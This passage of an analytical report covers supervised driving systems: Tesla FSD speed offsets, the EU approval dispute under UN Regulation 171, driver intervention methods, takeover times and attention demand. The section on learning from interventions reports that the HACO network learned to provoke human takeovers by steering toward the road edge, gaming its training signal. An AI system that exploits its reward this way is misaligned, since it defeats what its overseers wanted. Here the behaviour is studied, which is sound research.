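In the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), Tesla had warned owners that FSD's chosen speed may differ from the limit and that the driver must control the speed at all times. The default profile in the 2026 manuals is Sloth, and the car keeps the selected profile between trips, so an owner whose car speeds has usually selected a faster one, perhaps on an earlier trip. Speeding is also easier to notice than most software errors because the speedometer shows it, and the driver can brake or choose a slower profile.

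Still, a driver who selects Standard is asking for "normal" speed, and learns only when the car gets there that this can mean 78 in a 50 zone. To stay within the law, she must compare the speedometer with the limit on every new stretch of road, which the cap made largely unnecessary. Lambert now uses FSD mainly on motorways and drives himself on other roads. Making the driver responsible for the car's speed is a workable legal rule, but it gives her a good reason to want a way to control that speed.

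### The Dutch approval

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla can release new driving software without asking a regulator first. In Europe, an authority must approve the system before anyone uses it on public roads. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of an EU regulation on vehicle approval. Article 39 allows provisional national approval for new technology that existing rules do not fully cover.

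According to Electrek (2026), RDW stressed that the European software "differs substantially" from the American version. It also said that other makers held similar approvals. BMW had one for hands-off motorway driving with lane changes, and Ford had one for BlueCruise, a hands-free system also approved under Article 39.

The style settings are among the differences. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that European drivers do not get the profiles from Sloth to Mad Max. They get two other functions:

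- **Speed Offset** lets the driver set a margin by which the car may exceed the limit it has detected. At first the margin could be as high as 50 per cent.
- **Contextual Max Speed** adjusts the maximum speed to the surroundings, including the flow of traffic. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, describes it as a function for cases where the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

European drivers therefore had roughly the control that Lambert wanted back. Whether a speed offset makes a car faster or slower depends on what the software would do without one. Lambert thought an offset would limit how much the American software speeds, which it does even when the driver hasn't told it to. European critics saw the offset as permission to speed, because they compared it with software that stays within the limit.

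RDW defended its decision in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Over more than 18 months, its staff did more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, in city traffic and extreme weather. They also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD against data from recent Teslas without it, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands using FSD "without any relevant incidents". RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

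RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, citing its strict monitoring of the driver. Its explanation gives no separate results for Speed Offset or Contextual Max Speed, so it supports the approval of the system more than the approval of these two functions. The Dutch kilometres don't show how safe the two functions are either, because they come to about 600 per car and RDW does not say how many were driven with an offset or what it counts as a relevant incident.

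### Sweden's objection

The Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU's technical committee on motor vehicles on 30 April 2026, recommending a vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the car's ability to exceed speed limits. The agency wrote that letting automated systems speed systematically "risks undermining the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation", according to TimesLIVE. A second Swedish agency, which represents the country on the committee, discussed its own concerns with Tesla and RDW on 4 June.

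According to InsideEVs, Tesla's answer is that the human remains in control and can take over at any time. Some authorities accepted this. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was still a concern, but that Estonia had recognised the Dutch approval because the driver has ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority said that drivers using FSD must keep to speed limits themselves.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Estonia and Denmark addressed who should pay the fine when a car breaks the speed limit, while Sweden asked whether a maker should sell a function for breaking it. A clear answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. The UN rules for these systems, for example, hold the driver responsible for the car's motion but still restrict the speed settings a maker may offer.

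### What UN Regulation 171 permits

In September 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety group, made a legal case for Sweden's general objection. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on member states to reject both speed functions. Its argument against Speed Offset rests on paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems. In the text UNECE adopted, that paragraph bars a system from letting the driver set "a default offset" that would put its maximum speed above the detected limit.

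The surrounding paragraphs are less strict than this suggests. The system must try to determine the speed limit, display it continuously, and let the driver set her own maximum speed. Nothing in the text prevents her from setting a maximum above the local limit, as long as it is within the system's designed range and the highest limit in the country. The system must then show a visual signal whenever the car is over the local limit.

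The Regulation rules out a margin that carries over from one speed limit to the next. Suppose a driver on a road with a limit of 50 km/h sets a maximum of 60, then enters a 30 zone. Her car's maximum must fall automatically to 30, and if she wants to do 36 there, she has to raise it again. A standing offset of 20 per cent would give the car a maximum of 60 on the first road and 36 on the second without any new decision from her.

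ETSC's reading of this text is hard to fault, since Speed Offset does almost exactly what the paragraph forbids. The feature could be defended under another paragraph, on avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic, but a specific ban would normally outweigh that paragraph's general aim, which is to be met in a "safety-oriented way".

An exemption would be a better defence, because Article 39 exists to exempt new technology from rules like this one. The Dutch approval exempts FSD from several UN rules. But Mannes reports in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD* that, according to ETSC, the ban on offsets is not one of them, and Tesla never asked for an exemption from it. RDW did not immediately respond to Reuters on this point. If ETSC is right, the approval covered a function that the ordinary rules prohibit, without an exemption for it.

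ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed more on policy than on legal grounds. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, ETSC accepts that road layout and signs can help a car work out the limit, but opposes using the speed of other cars, because speeding drivers are poor evidence of the legal limit. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) quotes ETSC's warning that the function would let a car use other people's offences to justify its own, and would give every manufacturer a model to copy.

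That concern grows with the number of cars that use such a function. One car that matches the traffic has little effect on it, but if most cars on a road set their speed partly by the others, a few fast drivers could raise the speed of many without anyone having chosen that outcome. Traficom's description suggests a narrower function that matters only when the car is unsure of the limit, so the seriousness of the problem would depend on how often that happens.

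The Regulation is much more lenient about following distance. A system must help the driver keep the gap that national law requires, but for cars a maker can meet this requirement by always displaying the current gap setting or by having the car tell the driver at first use that the setting is below 2 seconds. A maker that does either may offer a gap of 1 second, which was shorter than the minimum safe distance in the earlier example. Other provisions limit how sporty a profile can feel. For lane keeping, a maker may specify at most 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, less than Surmann's simulated car reached at its most aggressive setting.

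### The Belgian road test

A week before ETSC's statement, the Belgian organisation johanna.be published the results of an FSD road test from that summer. Europa Press reports that the car repeatedly recognised signs for a 30 km/h limit and then ignored them. It also tried several times to overtake cyclists where Belgian law forbids it.

ETSC pointed out that the testers had used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so the results concern the car's ability to read and apply speed limits, not the effects of a style setting. The results also don't establish how often an ordinary driver would encounter the faults the testers observed, or how a person would have driven the same route.

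The offset applies to the speed limit the car is using, even if that limit is wrong. If a car takes the limit to be 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, an offset of zero lets it drive at 50 km/h, and an offset of 10 per cent lets it drive at 55 km/h, which is 83 per cent above the real limit. Most of that excess comes from the error rather than the offset. A strict cap on the offset therefore does little to protect pedestrians in a 30 km/h zone if the car has the wrong limit.

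### From 50 per cent to 10

Germany ended the deadlock over speed on 6 October 2026, when its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla had agreed to limit the margin to 10 per cent. He also promised to support rapid approval throughout the EU. RDW approved the change on 3 November. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) describes the update, which applies to cars with Tesla's newer computer hardware. The margin returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW did not specify which functions, so it is unclear whether Contextual Max Speed is one of them.

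| Detected limit | Maximum with the old 50% margin | Maximum with the new 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 195 km/h (in theory) | 143 km/h |

The system also has a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which RDW says will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. The German government had considered "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading. The new name fits the law better, because a driver who believes her car drives itself has less reason to think she is responsible for its speed.

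The smaller margin removes most of the danger that critics saw in the old one, but the earlier estimates of road deaths showed that even a 10 per cent rise in speed matters. RDW justifies the margin by saying that a car may need to depart from the limit for safety or to keep traffic flowing. It found no undesirable effects when it tested the new version, and treated the changes as minor.

The reset is at least as important as the lower figure. In America, FSD keeps Hurry selected from one trip to the next, whereas a European driver who wants to exceed the limit must set the offset again on every trip. This brings the system closer to the UN rule, because an offset that starts at zero is arguably no longer a "default". But once the driver has set it, the offset still carries over from a 50 road to a 30 zone without a new decision, which the Regulation's provisions on changing limits seem designed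 to prevent. The Regulation permits small tolerances for things like speedometer error, but the manufacturer must declare them and the driver can't choose them. Tesla's concession made the offset much less dangerous, but it isn't clearly lawful under the existing text.

### The vote on EU-wide approval

Member states may vote on the system in the technical committee on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), eleven countries had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, including Italy and Finland. Recognition doesn't commit a country to vote in favour, as Traficom has said publicly. National conditions also differ. Italy, for example, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

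If the committee rejects the proposal, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, which would also end the national recognitions. If the committee accepts it, the European Commission would have to propose changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate the technology, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Those changes could affect every carmaker, not only Tesla, and might include the rule on offsets.

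ETSC objects that the committee making that decision meets behind closed doors and that RDW has not published its test criteria or results. In September it asked governments to reject only the two speed functions and to postpone the vote until after a public debate. By December it was asking them not to approve the system at all. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

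Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that people will die if approval is delayed. That would be true if the system prevents more deaths than it causes, but it doesn't justify the margin, since regulators could approve the system without it. Tesla's evidence is also little help in judging the margin. *Article 39*, a collection of safety data that Tesla prepared for the European approval, breaks down crash rates by type of road, by period and by whether FSD or a person was driving, but not by speed profile or offset.

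## How a driver intervenes when the setting is not enough

Tesla answered critics of its speed functions by saying that the driver can take over at any time. A takeover is the most drastic of several ways to correct a car. The least drastic, choosing another style, helps with only some faults. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from production cars that people were supervising in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems, such as failing to prepare for a right turn, made up 35.8 per cent of the cases, lane changes 33.5 per cent and obstacles 22.3 per cent. A different style might have prevented some of the lane-change problems, but changing the style does not correct a wrong turn.

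The table shows how five kinds of intervention usually work, from lightest to heaviest. Details vary between makers.

| Intervention | What the driver does | What the system keeps doing | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the style | Moves a slider or picks a profile | All the steering and speed control | Nothing to return, since the system never stopped driving |
| Commanding a manoeuvre | Asks for one lane change, turn or stop | Carries out the manoeuvre | The system goes back to choosing manoeuvres itself |
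| Pressing the accelerator | Raises the speed with her foot | Steering | She lifts her foot |
| Sharing the wheel | Turns the wheel together with a motor | Steering with limited force, and often speed control | Gradually, as she relaxes her grip |
| Taking over | Steers, brakes or both | Usually only emergency functions | She switches the system on again |

### Commanding a single manoeuvre

In many supervised systems, a driver who wants to pass one lorry can use the indicator to request a single lane change, without setting a more aggressive driving style for the rest of the trip. The car moves over when it finds a gap.

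Conduct-by-Wire, a research project at the Technical University of Darmstadt, extended this idea to the whole drive. The driver chooses from a set of manoeuvres, such as following the lane, changing lanes or turning at a junction, and can adjust details such as the speed. She makes each tactical decision, and the car works out the path and follows it. She can get the overtake she wants, but she has to request each one, which takes more attention than setting a slider once.

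Commands can also go out of date. If the next lane is full when the driver asks for a lane change, the car must refuse or wait. A gap that opens twenty seconds later may be no use because her exit is now close. Designers have to decide how long a command stays valid and how the driver can tell that the car is still waiting to act on it.

In the H-mode, which Frank Flemisch and colleagues developed from the relationship between a rider and a horse, the driver guides the car by touch instead of through a menu. A rider can hold the reins loosely and let the horse find its way, or hold them tightly and direct it closely. In the car, the driver and the automation both act on a wheel or stick that can push back. On a "loose rein" the car does most of the driving, and the driver nudges the control to start a manoeuvre. On a "tight rein" she steers more directly, with the car's support. If a nudge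 is not enough, she can steer more closely without reaching for another device. The disadvantage is that nudges can be ambiguous, so the car must distinguish one that means "change lanes" from one that means "keep a little further left".

### Activating units inside a trained network

Conduct-by-Wire and the H-mode need a car designed to accept commands. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to add commands to a trained driving network without changing it. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where electrically stimulating particular areas of a primate's motor cortex produces particular movements.

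A network of this kind consists of units, each of which outputs a number at every time step. The main driving network had two layers of 256 units. Policy Dissection searches for units that track the car's motion:

1. The trained network drives for five episodes. Software records the output of every unit, along with measurements such as speed, yaw (the direction the vehicle points in) and distance from the side of the road.
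2. The software turns each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency over time.
3. For each measurement, it picks the unit whose spectrogram differs least from that of the measurement. A unit that flickers rapidly is a poor match for a speed that rises and falls slowly.
4. It compares the timing of the two signals to find out whether the unit should go up or down to raise the measurement.
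5. A person links the unit to a key. Pressing the key replaces the unit's output with a fixed value.

The fourth step uses the average phase difference $p$, which says how far one wave lags behind the other:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2|p|}{\pi}, \qquad v = c\,\rho$$

If the two signals rise and fall together, $p$ is 0 and $\rho$ is 1. If one rises while the other falls, $p$ is $\pi$ and $\rho$ is −1. The unit's input $v$ also depends on $c$, a strength that Li and colleagues usually found by trial and error.

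To brake, the person presses a key that pushes the speed unit toward lower speed. The other units keep working, so the car stays in its lane as it slows. To change lanes, the person activates the unit that tracks the distance to one side of the road. The override ends after a set time or when the person presses another key, and the network then drives as before.

The match in the third step shows only that a unit and a measurement vary together. To find out whether activating the units gives useful control, Li and colleagues trained networks on 50 simulated road scenes with light traffic and no obstacles, then tested them on 20 new scenes with three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers helped the networks in the test. PPO and SAC are two standard reinforcement learning methods.

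| Who drives | Time steps with human input, per run | Collision cost per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 406 | 0.47 | 95% |
| PPO network alone | 0 | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO network, person takes over by hand | 30.6 | 0.32 | 92% |
| PPO network, person activates units | 2.6 | 0.05 | 95% |
| SAC network alone | 0 | 5.75 | 75% |
| SAC network, person takes over by hand | 26.5 | 0.42 | 90% |
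| SAC network, person activates units | 2.9 | 0.80 | 95% |

A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination, even if it has hit something on the way. A separate measure counts the time steps in which the car is in a collision. With the PPO network, people who activated units reached the destination in 95 per cent of runs, and the car spent almost no time in collisions.

Human help clearly improved both networks, but the case for activating units rather than taking over by hand is weaker. With the SAC network, activating units led to about twice the collision cost of a manual takeover. Two variants of the PPO network, one with more layers and one with a different type of unit, succeeded in 90 and 88 per cent of runs, with collision costs of 0.48 and 0.35. The near-zero cost was therefore the best of four results. People in the shared-control tests also steered with a keyboard, which is clumsy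 and may have made manual takeovers look worse than they would with a wheel.

The measure of human input counts every time step of a manual takeover, but it counts a key press only once, even though the manoeuvre it starts may last for many steps. This accounts for most of the twelvefold difference between 30.6 and 2.6. The measure also covers only how busy the person's hands were, although the person had to watch the road throughout to know when to press "brake".

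Policy Dissection remains an early result. The driving networks received lists of measurements instead of camera images, and Li and colleagues say the method offers no theoretical guarantee of safety. Later systems for styles and requests, such as STAGE and Drive My Way, instead build the human's input into training. A slider trained this way is designed into the system, whereas Policy Dissection depends on the network happening to have a unit that works as a control. Two of the researchers, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou, have continued to work on networks that learn from a person's corrections.

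### Pressing the accelerator while the car steers

If the car hesitates at a green light or merges too slowly, the driver can press the accelerator. The car speeds up while the system keeps steering, and when she lifts her foot, the system returns to its target speed. She doesn't need to know which profile or slider position would have had the same effect.

While the driver presses the accelerator, many systems stop braking for traffic ahead, because they treat the press as her decision to go. A separate emergency brake may still act, but in many cars pressing the pedal firmly overrides that too. A driver who meant to add some speed must then also keep her distance from the car ahead, while the system continues to steer. Pressing the accelerator may also take the car past a speed cap.

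### Sharing the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer made the case for it in 2012, arguing that the driver should always remain in control, get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing, and benefit from it, such as through better performance or less effort.

A simple model treats both parties as springs. The driver pulls the wheel towards the angle she wants, $\theta_d$, with stiffness $k_d$. The motor pulls it towards $\theta_s$ with stiffness $k_s$. The wheel comes to rest where the two pulls cancel:

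$$\theta = \frac{k_d\,\theta_d + k_s\,\theta_s}{k_d + k_s}$$

When the driver relaxes her grip, $k_d$ falls and the wheel moves towards the motor's angle. Tightening her grip moves it towards her own angle, so she can take more control or give it back without pressing a button. This works only if the designers limit the motor's force to one she can overcome.

The driver and the system can also share the steering without a mechanical link. In blended control, software combines their two commands using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

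$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{driver}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{system}}$$

Suppose a crate lies in the middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left, or −10, while the system steers 10 degrees to the right. With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and the car drives straight into the crate. Either command alone would have avoided the crate. If the driver's weight is 0.7, the car steers 4 degrees to the left, which may not be enough.

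A haptic wheel can also settle at zero if the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, but she feels the wheel pulling against her and can respond. If she makes her arms four times as stiff as the motor, the wheel moves to 6 degrees left. With blended commands and no feedback through the wheel, she discovers the disagreement only when the car fails to turn.

One remedy is to choose between the two commands instead of averaging them. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) do this in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* while training a driving network. At each moment, their system compares the human's action with one from a physics-based model and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value. They chose this design because even expert drivers get tired or distracted and can teach a network badly.

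This rule protects the network from poor lessons during training, but on the road it would let the software reject a driver's swerve. That would go against the principle that the driver should always remain in control, and it would be hard to reconcile with rules that make her responsible for where the car goes.

### Taking over, and how long it takes

In a full takeover, the driver brakes or turns the wheel firmly and the system stops driving. Most research on takeover times concerns drivers with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of such drivers. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

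Takeover times varied widely. In one study, participants who had to brake for an obvious red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants given a 60-second countdown to take over took 19.8 seconds. People with plenty of time use it, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

Drivers tended to take over faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning was a sound or vibration, or when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They tended to be slower when they were using a handheld device or doing another task that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

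An earlier review of 25 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found an average takeover time of 2.96 seconds. It also reported averages for the most common time budgets (the time between the warning and the point where the system can no longer cope). The next table converts these times into distances for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second).

| Time budget | Distance to the obstacle | Mean takeover time | Distance covered before takeover | Distance left |
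|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 83 m | 1.14 s | 32 m | 52 m |
| 4 s | 111 m | 2.05 s | 57 m | 54 m |
| 6 s | 167 m | 2.69 s | 75 m | 92 m |
| 7 s | 194 m | 3.04 s | 84 m | 110 m |

A car braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier stopping-distance example, needs 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h. With 3 or 4 seconds of warning, the average driver therefore has slightly too little room even if she brakes fully at once, which she may not do. Karimi (2025) notes that most research finds that a short time budget makes takeovers faster but worse. One of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate, which is 278 metres at 100 km/h.

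Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer than average to take over, and that collisions come from the extremes of the distribution. They add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

These figures may be too high or too low for supervised driving. Zhang and colleagues left out studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and such drivers may react faster than the participants did. But a supervising driver may get no warning at all, and nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where participants could expect something to happen.

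Changing the driving style slows the car too gradually for an emergency. Suppose a driver travelling at 100 km/h sees an obstacle and takes 2.96 seconds to act, during which the car covers 82 metres. If she then brakes at 7 m/s², the car stops after a total of 137 metres. If she instead picks a calmer profile with a target of 80 km/h, and the car slows at a comfortable 1.67 m/s², it needs another 83 metres to reach that speed, for a total of 165 metres. A calmer style can prevent an emergency if she chooses it beforehand, because it gives her more time to react.

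### When the driver is wrong about what the system is doing

A driver can intervene correctly only if she knows which parts of the driving the system is doing. Getting this wrong is called mode confusion. For example, she may believe the car is still steering after a light touch on the wheel has switched automatic steering off. Or she may rest her foot on the accelerator and expect the car to brake for the queue ahead, although the pedal has suspended automatic braking. She may also make the opposite mistake, thinking she has full control when a motor is still steering and she has to push against it.

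A driver who is mistaken about the steering has very little time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the steering drops out at 100 km/h while the car points 1 degree away from the lane's direction, the car drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. It crosses the line after 1.75 seconds, well before the average takeover in the review of 25 studies.

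The time available to brake depends on the driving style. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the driver behind must begin braking within her time gap to avoid a collision. At a 1-second setting, she has one second to notice that the car ahead is braking, realise that her own car is not, and press the pedal. A 2-second setting gives her twice as long. Wrongly expecting the car to brake is therefore more dangerous with a closer style.

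The intermediate interventions make such mistakes more likely because the driver has more states to keep track of. A system that is either fully on or fully off has two. If the driver can suspend steering and speed control separately, there are four, and a pending lane change or a motor with variable force adds more. Designers can simplify the system by making it turn off both steering and speed control, with a clear sound, whenever the driver presses the brake. But a driver who only wanted to slow down a little then has to steer as well and turn the system back on afterwards.

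Even a driver who knows that the system is on may misjudge it. If the car approaches a queue without slowing, she can't safely wait to see whether it will brake late because of an aggressive profile or has failed to detect the queue. All these mistakes are harder to catch when the driver isn't watching the road.

### How systems learn from interventions

Each intervention is also a sign that the driver wanted the car to drive differently. Software can learn from these interventions, and if it infers the driver's preference correctly, the driver has to intervene less often.

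Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), who later worked on Policy Dissection, built a system for this purpose in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. A person with their hands on a real steering wheel supervised an untrained network as it drove in a simulator. When the car was about to do something dangerous, the person pressed a paddle and drove it to safety. The network, called HACO, learned to rate the person's actions above its own wherever the person had stepped in, and it received no score for good driving.

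That rule alone produced a strange result. Because states in which the person took over were linked to highly rated actions, the network learned to provoke takeovers by driving straight for the edge of the road. Tested without a person, it never reached its destination. HACO therefore adds a penalty at the first moment of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

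Here $a_n$ is the network's action and $a_h$ is the person's, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two pairs. It is 2 when the directions are opposite, as when the network accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, and 0 when they are the same, even if the network brakes gently and the person brakes hard.

A fixed penalty for every takeover would be simpler, but it also failed. People react late, so by the time they take over, the network may already be correcting its error, and the penalty would fall on a correct action. The car trained with a fixed penalty never moved. Each of these two tests was a single training run, but both failed completely.

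With the penalty above, HACO reached its destination in 83 per cent of new scenes after about 50 minutes of training. During training, the person overrode the network in 8,316 of 30,000 time steps, or 28 per cent, and had to watch for the next mistake the rest of the time.

HACO also learned to drive slowly and often give way at junctions, though nobody had asked for this. It learned this style because people usually slowed the car down when they took over to avoid danger. A driver who intervenes only when she is frightened would teach her car to be cautious, even if she likes to drive briskly.

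Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried to get more out of each correction. Their system, PPL, shows the person where the car will be over the next second if it continues with its current action. If the predicted path looks dangerous, the person takes over before the car gets there. PPL then assumes that the person would also have preferred the correction at the first few points on the predicted path, and trains the network with

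$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a^+|s)^\beta}{\pi(a^+|s)^\beta + \pi(a^-|s)^\beta}\right]$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is how likely the network is to choose action $a$ in situation $s$, $a^+$ is the person's action, $a^-$ is the network's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. This is the Bradley–Terry formula that STAGE uses to compare driving styles, applied here to a correction and the action it replaced. A second loss makes the network imitate the person's driving directly.

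Extending the correction over four predicted time steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best. The network learned less from each intervention when the correction covered fewer steps, and what it learned became unreliable when the correction covered more, because a steering movement that is correct now may be wrong once the car has moved on.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods over 10,000 time steps each, with a real person supervising. With PPL, the person drove for 2,900 steps and the car reached its destination in 76 per cent of test runs. With HACO, the person drove for 6,300 steps and the car succeeded in 11 per cent. The gap reflects how fast each method learns rather than how well it can eventually drive, since HACO had reached 83 per cent in its own test after three times as much training. The human share of driving with PPL, 29 per cent, was also close to HACO's share in that longer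 test, so PPL saves human driving by shortening the training.

Cai and colleagues measure effort by the number of steps the human drives. They argue that the displayed path also makes supervision less tiring, which is plausible, but the step count doesn't measure how tired the person gets. They tested only in simulation, and they assume that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

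The 11,162 real-road takeovers that Ren and colleagues used for training included late reactions and unnecessary interventions, which sometimes happened because a driver didn't trust a sound plan. A network that copies late swerves learns to swerve late, so Ren and colleagues shift each recorded correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also add variations on the car's own plans in case the takeover was unnecessary. A second network scores all these candidates. For the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaces the recorded driving as the training example if it scores clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.

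They tested the result on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original network passed 70.9 per cent of them. Copying the recorded driving raised this to 75.3 per cent, and the corrected examples raised it to 81.6 per cent. In scenes where another car cut in, plain copying made the network slightly worse, as one would expect if many drivers had reacted late. Allowing shifts of up to 2.5 seconds also worked better than a limit of 1.5 seconds, which suggests that some corrections came more than 1.5 seconds too late.

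The other vehicles in these scenes repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The car passed a scene mainly by not hitting anything, so the test doesn't show whether drivers would take over less often. A driver might take over because the car is too timid, and a collision test would not measure whether that had improved.

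## How much attention the driver still has to pay

Liu and colleagues conclude that STAGE makes "low attention cost" self-driving possible because a person only has to set one number. They did not measure anyone's attention, and they report no data on where the person at the slider looked, how long an adjustment took or how much attention was left for anything else.

A supervised car requires the driver's attention for watching, changing the settings and intervening. A style setting may reduce the need to intervene, but it doesn't reduce the need to watch.

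### A measure of attention demand

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure of how much of a person's time a robot takes up:

$$\text{attention demand} = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}$$

$IE$ is interaction effort, roughly the time the person spends dealing with the robot. $NT$ is neglect tolerance, the time the robot can then go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

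Suppose the woman on the motorway takes 3 seconds to adjust the slider and can then leave it alone for 5 minutes. The attention demand is 3 / (3 + 300), or about 1 per cent. If she had to readjust it for every new traffic situation, say every 30 seconds, the demand would be 3 / (3 + 30), or about 9 per cent.

These figures assume that only the slider needs her attention. Suppose she can safely look away from the road for 2 seconds at a time, and each check of the road takes 2 seconds. The attention demand is then 2 / (2 + 2), or 50 per cent, however rarely she touches the slider. Even 50 per cent is too low, because the UN rules on supervised driving require her to monitor the road permanently. Olsen and Goodrich say that for ordinary driving the neglect tolerance is so short that attention demand approaches 100 per cent.

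They also use the inverse of attention demand to estimate how many robots one person can operate. At 1 per cent, the woman could operate about a hundred cars. Nobody could supervise that many cars in traffic, so the 1 per cent figure leaves out most of the work.

Good systems can drive for many minutes without help, but this doesn't make their neglect tolerance much longer than 2 seconds, because a driver can't tell in advance when she will have to step in. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, studied 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a supervised hands-free system, for a month. The system switched itself off 265 times in about 8,900 kilometres, an average of once every 33 kilometres, or about every 20 minutes at 100 km/h. Such an average is good enough for a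 robot that merely stops when it gets stuck, but a single missed moment in a car can be fatal.

The slider can affect the 50 per cent figure. If the car ahead brakes hard and her own car does not react, she has to start braking within her time gap (see the previous section). At a gap of 1 second, a 2-second look away may be too long. If she limits each look away to 1 second and still needs 2 seconds to check the road, her attention demand rises to 67 per cent. A more aggressive setting can therefore demand more attention, even if she likes the driving better and intervenes less. Similarly, Olsen and Goodrich describe how slowing a robot down increases the time it can be left alone.

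### What it costs to change the setting

According to Olsen and Goodrich, thinking usually takes more effort than operating the controls. The driver has to notice that she dislikes how the car is driving, decide that the setting is the cause, and check whether changing it helped. Timing how long her hand is on the slider doesn't measure this mental effort. They also warn that a more capable machine can be harder to instruct, and the extra time spent instructing it can cancel out the time it saves. A spoken request such as "overtake when you can, but not so close to lorries" can express more than a slider, but it takes longer to compose and check.

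Recordings of drivers suggest that operating the controls takes little time. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 drivers in the Boston area who used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. On motorways and similar roads, three groups of these drivers spent between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of their time using the steering wheel buttons for any purpose. They spent another 1.3 to 1.6 per cent using the centre screen and its controls.

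The timing and length of each glance can matter more than the total time spent looking away. In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published voluntary guidelines for electronic devices built into cars. They recommend that drivers be able to complete a task without looking away from the road for more than 2 seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 60 metres in 2 seconds and 360 metres in 12. The guidelines mainly concern tasks such as entering an address, so they may not formally apply to setting a driving style, but they are still a useful standard for it.

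If adjusting the slider takes 3 seconds of looking, doing it in one look would exceed the 2-second limit, but splitting it into two 1.5-second looks would not. The 12-second limit applies to each task, not the whole trip, so a driver could adjust the slider twenty times in one trip without exceeding it. A 2-second glance is also much riskier at a 1-second time gap than at a 3-second one, but the guidelines don't account for the gap.

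A continuous slider on a touchscreen is probably one of the worst controls for this purpose, because the driver has to look to find it and look again to see where she has set it. A wheel or button that clicks lets her count steps by touch, but it offers less of the fine control that Liu and colleagues wanted. In the Tesla Model 3, small scroll wheels on the steering wheel change the speed and following distance, but the car shows the result on the centre screen, so the driver still has to look away from the road to check it.

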